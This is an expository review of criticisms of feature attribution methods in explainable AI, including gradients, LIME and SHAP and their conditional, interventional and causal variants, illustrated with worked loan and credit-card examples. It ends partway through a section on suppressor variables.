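# Criticisms of feature attribution in explainable AI: causation, usefulness and uncertainty

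## What feature attributions are and what the critics say

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input to a machine-learning model, showing how much that input contributed to the output. It is a technique in explainable AI, a field that aims to make complex models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. The best-known attribution methods appeared between 2013 and 2017. Their designers offered them as a way to find faults in models, and hoped that people such as doctors would use them to judge when to trust a prediction. Critics have since argued that people interpret the scores as causal although they are based on correlations, that the scores do little to help the people who use them, and that they omit the uncertainty in both the model and the explanation.

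A bank refuses a loan to an applicant whose risk of default its model puts at 34%, against 12% for the average applicant. The loan officer sees a bar chart of reasons: existing debt +14 points, two late payments +9, a short time in the current job +5, a good income −6. The bars add up to the 22-point difference between this applicant and the average. The figures in this example are invented, but the format is real. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes influence measures meant to show how much each variable contributed to a rejection, and *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports that financial firms already use techniques for summarising a model's decisions.

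The model behind such a chart is often a black box, either because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. The chart is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that software computes it after training without changing the model. Counterfactuals are another kind of post-hoc explanation. They describe a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, whereas attributions divide one prediction among all the inputs.

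### Four ways to compute the scores

The simplest score is the gradient, which is how fast a model's output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers, which give each image a score for every class, such as "dog". A pixel's importance was the absolute size of the class score's gradient at that pixel (in a colour image, the largest of the three channel values). A heat map of these values is called a saliency map. The reasoning starts from linear models, where a pixel's weight shows its importance directly. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image.

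A feature's gradient can be zero even when the feature has affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network whose output equals x between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for every larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The paper proposes a method called Integrated Gradients, which compares the actual input with a baseline, a neutral input such as a black image. The method averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the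 whole change in the output.

That result illustrates completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Unlike raw gradients, Integrated Gradients has this property for practically any network.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, does not use gradients and works on any model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) described the procedure. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the scores. In the paper's medical example, LIME explains a prediction of flu by listing sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of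 fatigue as evidence against it.

SHAP scores features using a method from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members when each member's worth depends on who else is playing. Each member's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) treats the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. Before any feature is known, the best guess is the model's average output. The guess changes as each feature becomes known, and a feature's SHAP value is the average change it makes over all the possible orders.

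For example, let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ be a model with two features, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance and neither affects the other. The output to explain is f(1,1) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If neither feature is known, x₁ and x₂ each average 0.5 and their product averages 0.25, so the baseline is 1.25. If only x₁ = 1 is known, the average output is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. By symmetry, it is also 2 if only x₂ = 1 is known.

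| Order in which the features become known | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The two scores sum to 1.75, which is 3 − 1.25, so completeness holds. Each score includes a share of the product term, which belongs to neither feature alone. The chart for this prediction would show two equal bars but not that the features interact.

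Real models have more features, and each one doubles the number of combinations of known and unknown features, so thirty features make over a billion. The software therefore estimates SHAP values, and several of Lundberg and Lee's shortcuts assume that the features are independent. When features are correlated, the scores depend on whether the analyst infers the unknown values from the known ones (conditional attribution) or draws them independently of the known ones (interventional attribution).

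Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that this proof leaves open what "missing" means, so it does not determine a single set of scores for a given prediction. For Integrated Gradients, other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied new proofs that hold within a stated class of methods.

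So the methods can all be correct by their own definitions and still disagree. In the example above, the gradient at (1,1) is 2 for each feature, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of (0,0) gives 1.5, and SHAP gives 0.875. Part of that difference comes from the different baselines, but methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it alone limits the result. The Shapley method splits the credit evenly, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have risen. They concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". The differences are large on real models. Krishna and colleagues, whose study Sarpong and Commey summarise, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median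 rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

### What "this feature matters" can mean

The loan officer who sees "existing debt +14" may take it to mean that debt matters. That sentence can express three different relations:

- **Model dependence:** changing the debt figure changes the model's output.
- **Association:** applicants with more debt default more often.
- **Causation:** debt makes people default, so that paying it off would lower the risk.

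Model dependence, association and causation often do not occur together. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The model depended on the word, and the word was associated with the class, but it did not cause posts to be about atheism. The example also shows how attributions can be useful, because the scores, as descriptions of the model, revealed a fault that the accuracy figure had hidden.

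A model's predictions can be associated with a feature that the model does not use. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives an example from criminal justice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race, and both inputs correlate with race in the data she has worked with. Someone who fits a second, simpler model to the predictions could therefore arrive at the rule that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That rule might reproduce the predictions well but misdescribe how the original model calculates them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and concluded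 that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

A model can also depend on an input that is not associated with the outcome. A model trained on few cases may learn a pattern that occurred in its sample only by chance.

The applicant cares most about causation, which is furthest from what the software calculates. Typing a smaller debt into the form changes only the model's input, whereas paying off the debt may also change her savings or job prospects. A SHAP value doesn't predict even the effect of changing the input. In the worked example, each feature scores 0.875, but switching x₁ from 1 to 0 while x₂ stays at 1 lowers the output by 2, from 3 to 1. The score compares the feature's actual value with its average value and averages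 the result over the possible sets of other known features, a comparison few loan officers would think to ask for.

The chart is also subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Prediction uncertainty is how far the 34% may be from the truth, because default is partly chance or because the bank has seen few applicants like this one. Explanation uncertainty is how much the bars would change if the bank had used another sample, run the training again or picked a different, equally accurate model.

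### The three charges and where they come from

**Causation.** Critics say that people read attributions as statements about what causes an outcome, although the scores only summarise a model that has learned correlations. Rudin made an early version of this criticism. She warned that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and that many methods do not explain even the model, because they show only trends in how predictions relate to features. She proposed names such as "summaries of predictions" instead. The methods' designers had to some degree encouraged people to read attributions as information about the world. Lundberg and Lee, for example, open their paper by saying that interpreting a model correctly "supports understanding of the process being modeled". Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associational quantities,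 which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors rarely state those assumptions.

A defender can answer that this criticism is too sweeping when the question is only about the model. Running the model on a changed input is an intervention, and a score built from such runs describes a real effect on the output. The criticism is strongest when attributions are used to draw conclusions about the world.

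Mathematical analysis can establish what a feature's score would be under given assumptions about the data, but not how often a method goes wrong on a particular bank's records. Tests with known answers come closer to measuring that error rate. A researcher generates data in which only certain features cause the outcome, trains a model, and checks which features the method credits. The error rate measured this way is specific to the generated data.

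**Usefulness.** Critics argue that attributions do not help the people who receive them to understand a model, make better decisions or notice its mistakes. Rudin's best-known example is a photograph of a Siberian husky. The saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so the map shows a user "where the network is looking" but not what the network does with that part of the image. She adds that papers tend to print only the map for the correct class, so readers don't see the comparison that would reveal this weakness.

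Two 2021 articles extended this criticism to medicine. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), Ghassemi and colleagues argued that an explanation is not a justification, because a doctor may learn how a model arrived at its output and still have no reason to accept the output as true. Babic and colleagues thought that explanations could do harm by giving users a false impression that they understand the model better. They call this "ersatz understanding" in a passage quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

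Hatherley and colleagues grant that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but deny that this makes them useless. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment, and people rely on those experts anyway. Scientists gain a good deal of understanding from idealised models that are literally false. On this view, an explanation should be judged by whether it helps a clinician predict how the system will behave and work well with it. This seems right but incomplete. Rudin's argument that explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would simply be the original model, shows only that they leave something out, as a useful street map also does.

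The two sides also compare attributions with different things. Hatherley and colleagues ask whether a clinician does better with a black box and an explanation than with the black box alone. Rudin compares the explained black box with an interpretable model that could replace it. She cites a model of three short rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, that was about as accurate on records from Broward County, Florida, as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. Based on such cases, she proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. An attribution could therefore help a clinician and still not justify using the black box, if an interpretable model did as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal with the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model, and predicts that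 black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as credit records, and she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She also grants that attributions can help find faults. One network had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-ray images, which reflected the equipment and not the patient's condition, and she writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem.

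Arguments alone cannot settle whether attributions help, so researchers run experiments in which some participants see the scores and others see only the prediction, and then measure who decides better. The most informative measure is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A participant who agrees with the AI more often may be making more mistakes. Study volunteers don't face the same pressures as, for example, a loan officer with a deadline, so researchers also need to observe how people use attributions at work.

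**Uncertainty.** The last charge is that attributions are presented as settled numbers, without the prediction uncertainty or the explanation uncertainty. It has no founding text of the same standing as those behind the other two charges. Ribeiro and colleagues raised part of it themselves in 2016, when they noted that a linear formula may fit a model badly even close to the input, and suggested estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. Rudin objected that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and that a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust any of them. Both points concern faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model computes. The full charge is broader, because even a perfectly faithful chart would describe only one trained model, and the bank might easily have ended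 up with another.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an attribution is a statistic, an idea close to Rudin's "summaries". It reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, much as a mean reduces a dataset. On this view, an attribution doesn't have to reproduce the model, just as a mean doesn't have to reproduce the data. But statistics need a clear meaning, and Bordt and colleagues think attributions lack one, because the various methods are all said to measure which features are important but give very different answers.

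The comparison with statistics also suggests adding an error bar to each score, but that may not be enough. Bordt and colleagues note that scientists regularly misread confidence intervals and p-values, whose meaning is not in dispute. Statistical studies can measure how large the error bars should be by retraining a model on fresh samples and measuring how much the scores change. Experiments with people are again needed to test whether seeing the error bars helps a loan officer make better decisions.

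## Which causal questions an attribution can answer

The criticism that attributions are merely correlational applies to some Shapley values but not others. It depends on how the software fills in the features it treats as unknown, and on whether the causal question is about the model or the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates both points with a two-feature example. The version below recasts it as a bank's records.

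The bank records whether each customer has an overdraft (x₁) and a credit card (x₂), using 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half the customers have both and half have neither, so the two features are always equal. The bank's model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, predicts default (an output of 1) for anyone with an overdraft and ignores the credit card. For a customer with both products, the input is (1,1) and the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

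### Two ways to treat an unknown feature

A Shapley value needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With two features, averaging over the two orders gives the first a score of

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

The dispute is about v. Let xₛ stand for the known values, Xᵣ for the remaining features, which vary from customer to customer, and E for an average. The two main candidates are:

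- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ]. The average runs over the customers who share the known values.
- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ)]. The average runs over all customers, with the known values typed over their own.

Some authors call the first version observational and the second marginal. The two agree when the features are independent. In the bank's records, they differ only when the software is given just x₂ = 1. Every customer with a card has an overdraft, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional calculation enters a card for every customer but leaves the overdrafts unchanged. Half the customers have an overdraft, so the average is 0.5.

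| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| v, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v, only x₁ = 1 known | 1 | 1 |
| v, only x₂ = 1 known | 1 | 0.5 |
| v, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ (overdraft) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Score of x₂ (credit card) | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores, and it would still give that feature some credit if the correlation were weaker. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) calculates the scores for a linear model with two standardised features and shows that the ignored feature's credit is proportional to its correlation with the other one. If the correlation between cards and overdrafts were 0.4 instead of 1, the card would get 0.1 of the 0.5.

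This doesn't break the rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. The rule applies to v, and under the conditional v the card adds something, because learning that the customer has one raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The theorem holds, but a reader who takes it to be about f misunderstands what it guarantees.

### Why the interventional score is causal about the model

Janzing and colleagues separate two things that normally have the same value: a fact about the customer, and the number that somebody enters into the model. In ordinary use the fact determines the entry. A person testing the model can overwrite the entry, though, and the customer's actual overdraft, card and everything else stay as they were. The other entries therefore keep their usual distribution, including any correlations among themselves. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(Xₛ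 = xₛ) means forcing the features in S to take the values xₛ, the expected output after such a test is

E[output | do(Xₛ = xₛ)] = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ)],

and the right-hand side is the interventional value function. Nobody has to know why cards and overdrafts go together. The only causal fact in the derivation is that a model's inputs determine its output, which is true of any program.

An interventional Shapley value is therefore an average of results from experiments on the model. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey class most attribution methods as associational, including every gradient-based method, but they describe this value function as a hard intervention. Nudging an entry is also an intervention, so by the same reasoning a gradient describes a causal effect on the model. Their classification is right only if "changing a feature" means changing the customer.

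Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but their shortcut of treating features as independent yields the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues think the shortcut gave the right quantity and the definition was wrong. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" the software with better estimates of the conditional averages. Readers therefore can't tell from the name SHAP alone which scores a chart shows. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the general-purpose algorithm KernelSHAP estimates interventional values, while TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for decision-tree models, has a conditional and an interventional form. The conditional form takes its averages from the tree itself, so it would still give the card a score of zero if the tree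 split only on overdrafts.

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average. They used simulated data with three and ten features, and smartphone recordings of people's movements. Interventional scores came closer to this target than conditional scores in every test. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional score equals the target apart from sampling error. The tests show how far conditional scores depart from a model's weights, but not that an explanation should report those weights.

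### The case for the conditional version

The interventional calculation could establish that the card makes no difference only by running the model on (0,1), a customer with a card and no overdraft. The bank has no such customers. Suppose its model returned some number a for (1,0) and b for (0,1), while still returning 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1). The values of a and b would not affect any real customer, but the interventional scores would be (1 + a − b)/4 for the overdraft and (1 + b − a)/4 for the card. With a = 1 and b = 0, these are the scores in the table. With a = 0 and b = 1, the card gets all the credit, and with a = 0 and b = 5, the scores are −1 and 1.5. The conditional scores are 0.25 each for all these models, because the models treat every existing customer in the same way. Someone who cares only about how a model treats actual people has a reason to prefer the conditional scores.

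The same problem occurs with real models. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset where one column is the product of two others. Interventional software almost always breaks that relation when it replaces some of the values, so it tests the model on rows unlike any in the model's training data. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real people's data but behave differently on the artificial rows, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

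Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, measured how much a model's behaviour away from the data can distort interventional scores. Two of the three had helped make the original case for interventional values. They computed scores for 500 cases, using a model that depends on only one of two correlated features (correlation 0.85). Interventional scores ranked the right feature first every time, while conditional scores ranked the ignored feature first in more than 30% of cases. Then they changed the model only outside a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data. Its test error stayed at zero, but interventional scores ranked the wrong feature first in more than half of the cases.

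Taufiq and colleagues' remedy keeps the intervention but discards any row outside the region where data are plentiful. With it, the ignored feature ranked first in 4% of cases for the original model and about 10% for the altered one. They also built a biased classifier by hand for the records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County. It used only race for realistic rows and two irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. Their method ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first, while the interventional and conditional methods both ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. Taufiq and colleagues concede that the remedy trades causal accuracy for robustness. In the bank's case it loses all the causal accuracy, because discarding impossible customers removes the only runs that could distinguish the card from the overdraft, and the scores return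 to 0.25 each.

The other argument for conditional values concerns proxies. Suppose x₂ is a person's race and x₁ is the part of town where they live. An interventional score of zero for race would be correct, but the model could still disadvantage people of one race by turning them down because of where they live. Lenders once used neighbourhoods this way, a practice known as redlining. Kumar and colleagues describe the view of Adler and colleagues that a feature's influence should include what it reveals about the other features, which conditional scores take into account. An auditor could use such a score to flag possible proxies.

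The conditional score measures how much learning a person's race should change what one expects the model to output. This is an association, so the alarm does not show that the model uses race. Rudin accused ProPublica of making that inference about COMPAS, and conditional scores make this mistake easy. Rozenfeld reports that Chen and colleagues proposed using interventional values to be "true to the model" and conditional values to explore relationships in the data.

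Rozenfeld rejects this compromise and calls conditional values fundamentally unsound. He shows that, with two features, they equal the average of two sets of scores, one that treats x₁ as the cause of x₂ and one that treats x₂ as the cause of x₁. For the bank's customer, the first set is 0.5 and 0, the second is 0 and 0.5, and the average is 0.25 for each feature. He concludes that the conditional method turns correlation into causation in both directions at once. The algebra is correct for two features, but he asserts the extension to more without deriving it. His conclusion also follows only if one treats conditioning as an intervention, and an analyst who asks what a credit card reveals about the prediction doesn't need to treat it that way. The argument does rule out calling a conditional score the effect of a feature.

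Conditional scores have drawbacks even for those who accept their meaning. Estimating them exactly requires a separate probability distribution for every subset of features, so the analyst has to build a model of the data to explain the original model. The scores also depend on which columns are in the table. If the bank added a third product that always accompanied the other two, each feature's score would fall from 0.25 to 0.17, although the model would still use only the overdraft. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree if only one included an exact duplicate of a sensitive feature. If the bank instead began to hand out cards at random, the conditional scores would change to 0.5 for the overdraft and 0 for the card, even though the model stayed the same.

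Kumar and colleagues call the choice of value function a catch-22, which is fair if one wants a single all-purpose measure of importance. The choice is less of a problem for someone who has decided what to ask. A developer checking what the code responds to needs interventional values and some check for unrealistic rows, while an investigator looking for proxies needs conditional values.

### Adding a causal graph

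Neither version says what would happen to the prediction if the customer actually opened or closed an account. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, address this by refusing to separate the entry from the fact. Their value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ)],

where do() now means changing something about the customer and letting the consequences follow. If opening a credit card leads to an overdraft, the overdraft changes too, and the model sees both. To calculate this, somebody has to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which features cause which.

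Three policies could have produced the bank's records. Under the first, the bank gives a card to every customer with an overdraft, so x₁ causes x₂. Opening a card for someone doesn't change whether they have an overdraft, so v({2}) is 0.5 and the scores are 0.5 and 0. Under the second, the bank gives an overdraft to every customer with a card, so x₂ causes x₁. Opening a card then also gives the customer an overdraft, so v({2}) is 1 and the scores are 0.25 each. Under the third, the bank sells both in a package, which is their shared cause. Opening a card outside the package doesn't give the customer an overdraft, so the scores are again 0.5 and 0.

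Frye and colleagues propose another way to use causal knowledge, which both Heskes and Kumar discuss. Their asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional value function but average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the card (x₂) causes the overdraft (x₁), the card must come first, so it gets the whole 0.5 and the overdraft, the only feature the model uses, gets nothing. Heskes and colleagues also combine the restricted orders with their own value function. The table gives the overdraft's score first, then the card's.

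| Method | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

The customer, the records and the model are the same in every cell. The asymmetric conditional method assigns credit to the card even when the two products only share a cause. Heskes and colleagues regard this as an error, because opening a card would not change the prediction in that case.

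They want a graph because of how people explain things. They trained a model to predict daily bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., and compared 10 October with 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13°C on both days. The model predicted about 6,100 hires for the October day, which is low for that month, and about 6,200 for the December day, which is high. Interventional scores explained both predictions in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. Causal scores, which counted season as a cause of the weather, credited both season and temperature and distinguished the two days. The method can also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. Where x₂ causes x₁, it would report the card's 0.25 as wholly indirect, which helps prevent readers from thinking that the model reads the card.

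The choice between symmetric and asymmetric causal values is less settled. Heskes and colleagues think that people tend to blame the root cause when events unfold in time, which favours asymmetric values, but they had no user studies to support this preference and called for some. Asymmetric values are also unstable. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. When it does, each feature scores 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, with a causal influence of zero strength, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 0.5 respectively.

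### Default appears in none of the formulas

Every value function above averages f, the model's output, and none includes whether a customer actually defaults. The model might associate overdrafts with default because overdraft charges push people into default, because money troubles lead people both to run up overdrafts and to default, or because the two coincided by chance in the few dozen customers used to fit it. Given the same fitted model and the same links between products, every score in the table would be the same in all three cases, but withdrawing overdrafts would prevent defaults only in the first.

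The predicted event can even cause the feature. In the medical example from the LIME paper, sneezing counted as evidence for flu. An interventional score for sneezing would correctly show that entering it raises the model's output, but suppressing the sneeze would not cure the patient. A suppressor variable, which has no statistical link to the outcome, would also receive credit under an interventional score because the model responds to it. Janzing and colleagues state that their argument covers only the model as a technical system and makes no claim about causes outside the computer.

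Causal Shapley values are easier to mistake for statements about the outcome, and their defenders sometimes add to the confusion. Heskes and colleagues mostly write about effects on the prediction, but their discussion describes each score as an estimate of a feature's effect on the target. Taufiq and colleagues take the method to be about contributions to the true outcome. Effects on the prediction match effects on the outcome if the model has learned the true average outcome for every combination of features, no hidden factor influences both a feature and the outcome, and the outcome influences none of the features. A bank can partly test the first condition by comparing predictions with actual defaults. High accuracy is not evidence for the other two, because a hidden common cause can make a model more accurate.

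### Karimi's claim that explanation needs a true causal model

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, goes further than any of these repairs. Karimi argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they neglect the one thing that would settle their disputes, the true causal model of the system. This is a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its causes and some noise, and a probability distribution for the noise. With such a model, one can calculate how the data are distributed, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different.

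Karimi sorts the field's aims into six questions. Two are about the data (what explains its distribution, and what factors generate it). Two are about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal parts work). The last two are about decisions (why this decision was made, and why it would differ for another input). According to the sufficiency theorem, the true causal model is enough to answer all six, provided that there are no causal cycles, no common cause is missing and the noise terms are well defined. This is hard to dispute, because the true model contains everything needed to calculate the answers. But people may not understand those answers. Karimi grants that a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would be no help until someone translated it into concepts that people use.

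According to the necessity theorem, any causal model that differs from the true one, in a single equation or in its noise, gets at least one of the six questions wrong. This follows almost immediately from a definition and an assumption. The definition is that an answer is accurate and complete only if it matches the true model's answer exactly. The assumption is that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Karimi denies that the theorem is a tautology and compares the true causal model with the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which nobody has but which gives researchers a target. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem as a way to define a goal, but it gives a sceptic no independent reason to adopt that goal.

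The theorem is also about the six questions taken together, so it doesn't show that each one needs a causal model of the world. Someone who can run a model doesn't need one to learn how it turns inputs into outputs. The bank can enter (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) and record the outputs, 0, 0, 1 and 1. It then knows the whole function, whatever its policy on cards and overdrafts. Karimi's proof for this question assumes that an analyst without causal information has only the observed association between inputs and outputs, which hidden common causes, reverse causation or feedback may distort. That assumption holds for people who can observe the model but not run it, such as outsiders who study a proprietary score like COMPAS from court records. Someone who can run the model chooses the inputs, so no hidden factor influences them, and the outputs can't affect inputs that have already been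 entered.

Karimi's own scheme allows for this, because it assigns questions about the model to the model's causal structure and questions about bias in the data to the causal structure of the world. For a neural network, the variables are its layers and outputs, and the equations are in its code. So a causal model may well be necessary for questions about the network, but the network's owner already has one. The necessity claim therefore gives no reason to look for the causes of overdrafts when answering these questions.

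The criticism is much stronger when the customer asks what to do. Karimi's example is an applicant who is told that a higher level of education would have secured the loan. Getting a degree takes years and affects salary, so several of the applicant's details will have changed by the time they return to the bank, and advice based on changing only the education entry may be wrong. The credit card example has the same problem. If the bank ties overdrafts to cards, a customer who cancels the card loses the overdraft, and the prediction falls from 1 to 0 even though the model does not use the card. Under the other two policies, cancelling the card achieves nothing. The customer cannot determine from the records or the model which policy the bank follows.

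A critic could reply that a description of the model alone shouldn't be called an explanation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with nearly fifty authors including Karimi, name confusion about causation as one of the field's root problems. They want scientific explanations to connect predictions with real-world phenomena through causal relationships, domain knowledge or experiment. But they also accept technical analysis of models that makes no claims about the world, and interventional attributions belong in that category. Whether an attribution is called an explanation matters less than whether the person looking at the chart knows if it describes the model or the world.

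### Where the graph would come from

Causal repairs are hard to apply in practice because analysts rarely have the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a fully specified causal model is "hardly realistic", and that even someone with the complete graph and unlimited data could not calculate every causal effect. Karimi notes that methods for learning a graph from data usually assume that no common cause is missing, that the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that even unlimited data often leave several graphs possible. The bank's records fit all three graphs, because its three possible policies produce identical tables. To find out which graph is right, the bank would have to look up its policy, or give cards to some customers at random and see whether overdrafts follow.

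Heskes and colleagues offer a compromise that needs only a rough causal order between groups of features. For the bicycles, they placed the long-term trend before the season and the season before the weather. They then had to decide whether the features in each group are correlated because they share a cause or because they influence one another. This choice can matter as much as the order. Suppose the bank's analyst can't order the two products and puts them in one group. If the analyst assumes a shared cause, the scores are 0.5 and 0. If the analyst assumes mutual influence, both scores are 0.25.

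Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious weakness of asymmetric values, but the point applies to the whole family. Rozenfeld replies that leaving out the graph doesn't free an analyst from causal assumptions, because they are then implicit in the method. This is correct for questions about the customer. Someone who uses an interventional score to advise on credit cards has assumed that cards lead to nothing else, and would do better to state that assumption. No such assumption is needed for questions about the model, because of Janzing's separation of entries from facts.

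Karimi accepts that most practitioners will have to work with partial causal models, and that correlation-based explanations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies. For other uses, Karimi suggests sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumed causal model slightly and checking how much the explanation changes. A bank unsure which of the three policies applied in the past could calculate the causal scores under each and report the range, which is 0.25 to 0.5 for the overdraft and 0 to 0.25 for the card.

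## Proofs and counterexamples on misplaced credit

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still give most of the credit to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Let Y be the outcome, let X₂ be noise that is independent of Y, and let X₁ = Y − X₂. X₁ alone is a noisy measure of Y, but adding X₂ cancels the noise, so the best model is f = X₁ + X₂, which always equals Y.

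Suppose every variable averages zero, and take a case with Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so X₁ = −2. The model is linear, so each feature's interventional SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average. X₂ therefore scores +3 and X₁ scores −2. X₂'s score is larger in magnitude, although knowing X₂ alone reveals nothing about Y. The conditional value function doesn't solve the problem. If Y and X₂ are normally distributed with equal variance, it gives X₂ a score of 1 and X₁ a score of 0.

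### Suppressor variables

X₂ is a suppressor variable, which helps a model only by cancelling noise in another feature. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, the risk of a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure differs between age groups. A good model has to adjust each reading for the patient's age, so it gives age a weight even though the disease is equally common at all ages. Lighting and weather can have the same role in photographs.

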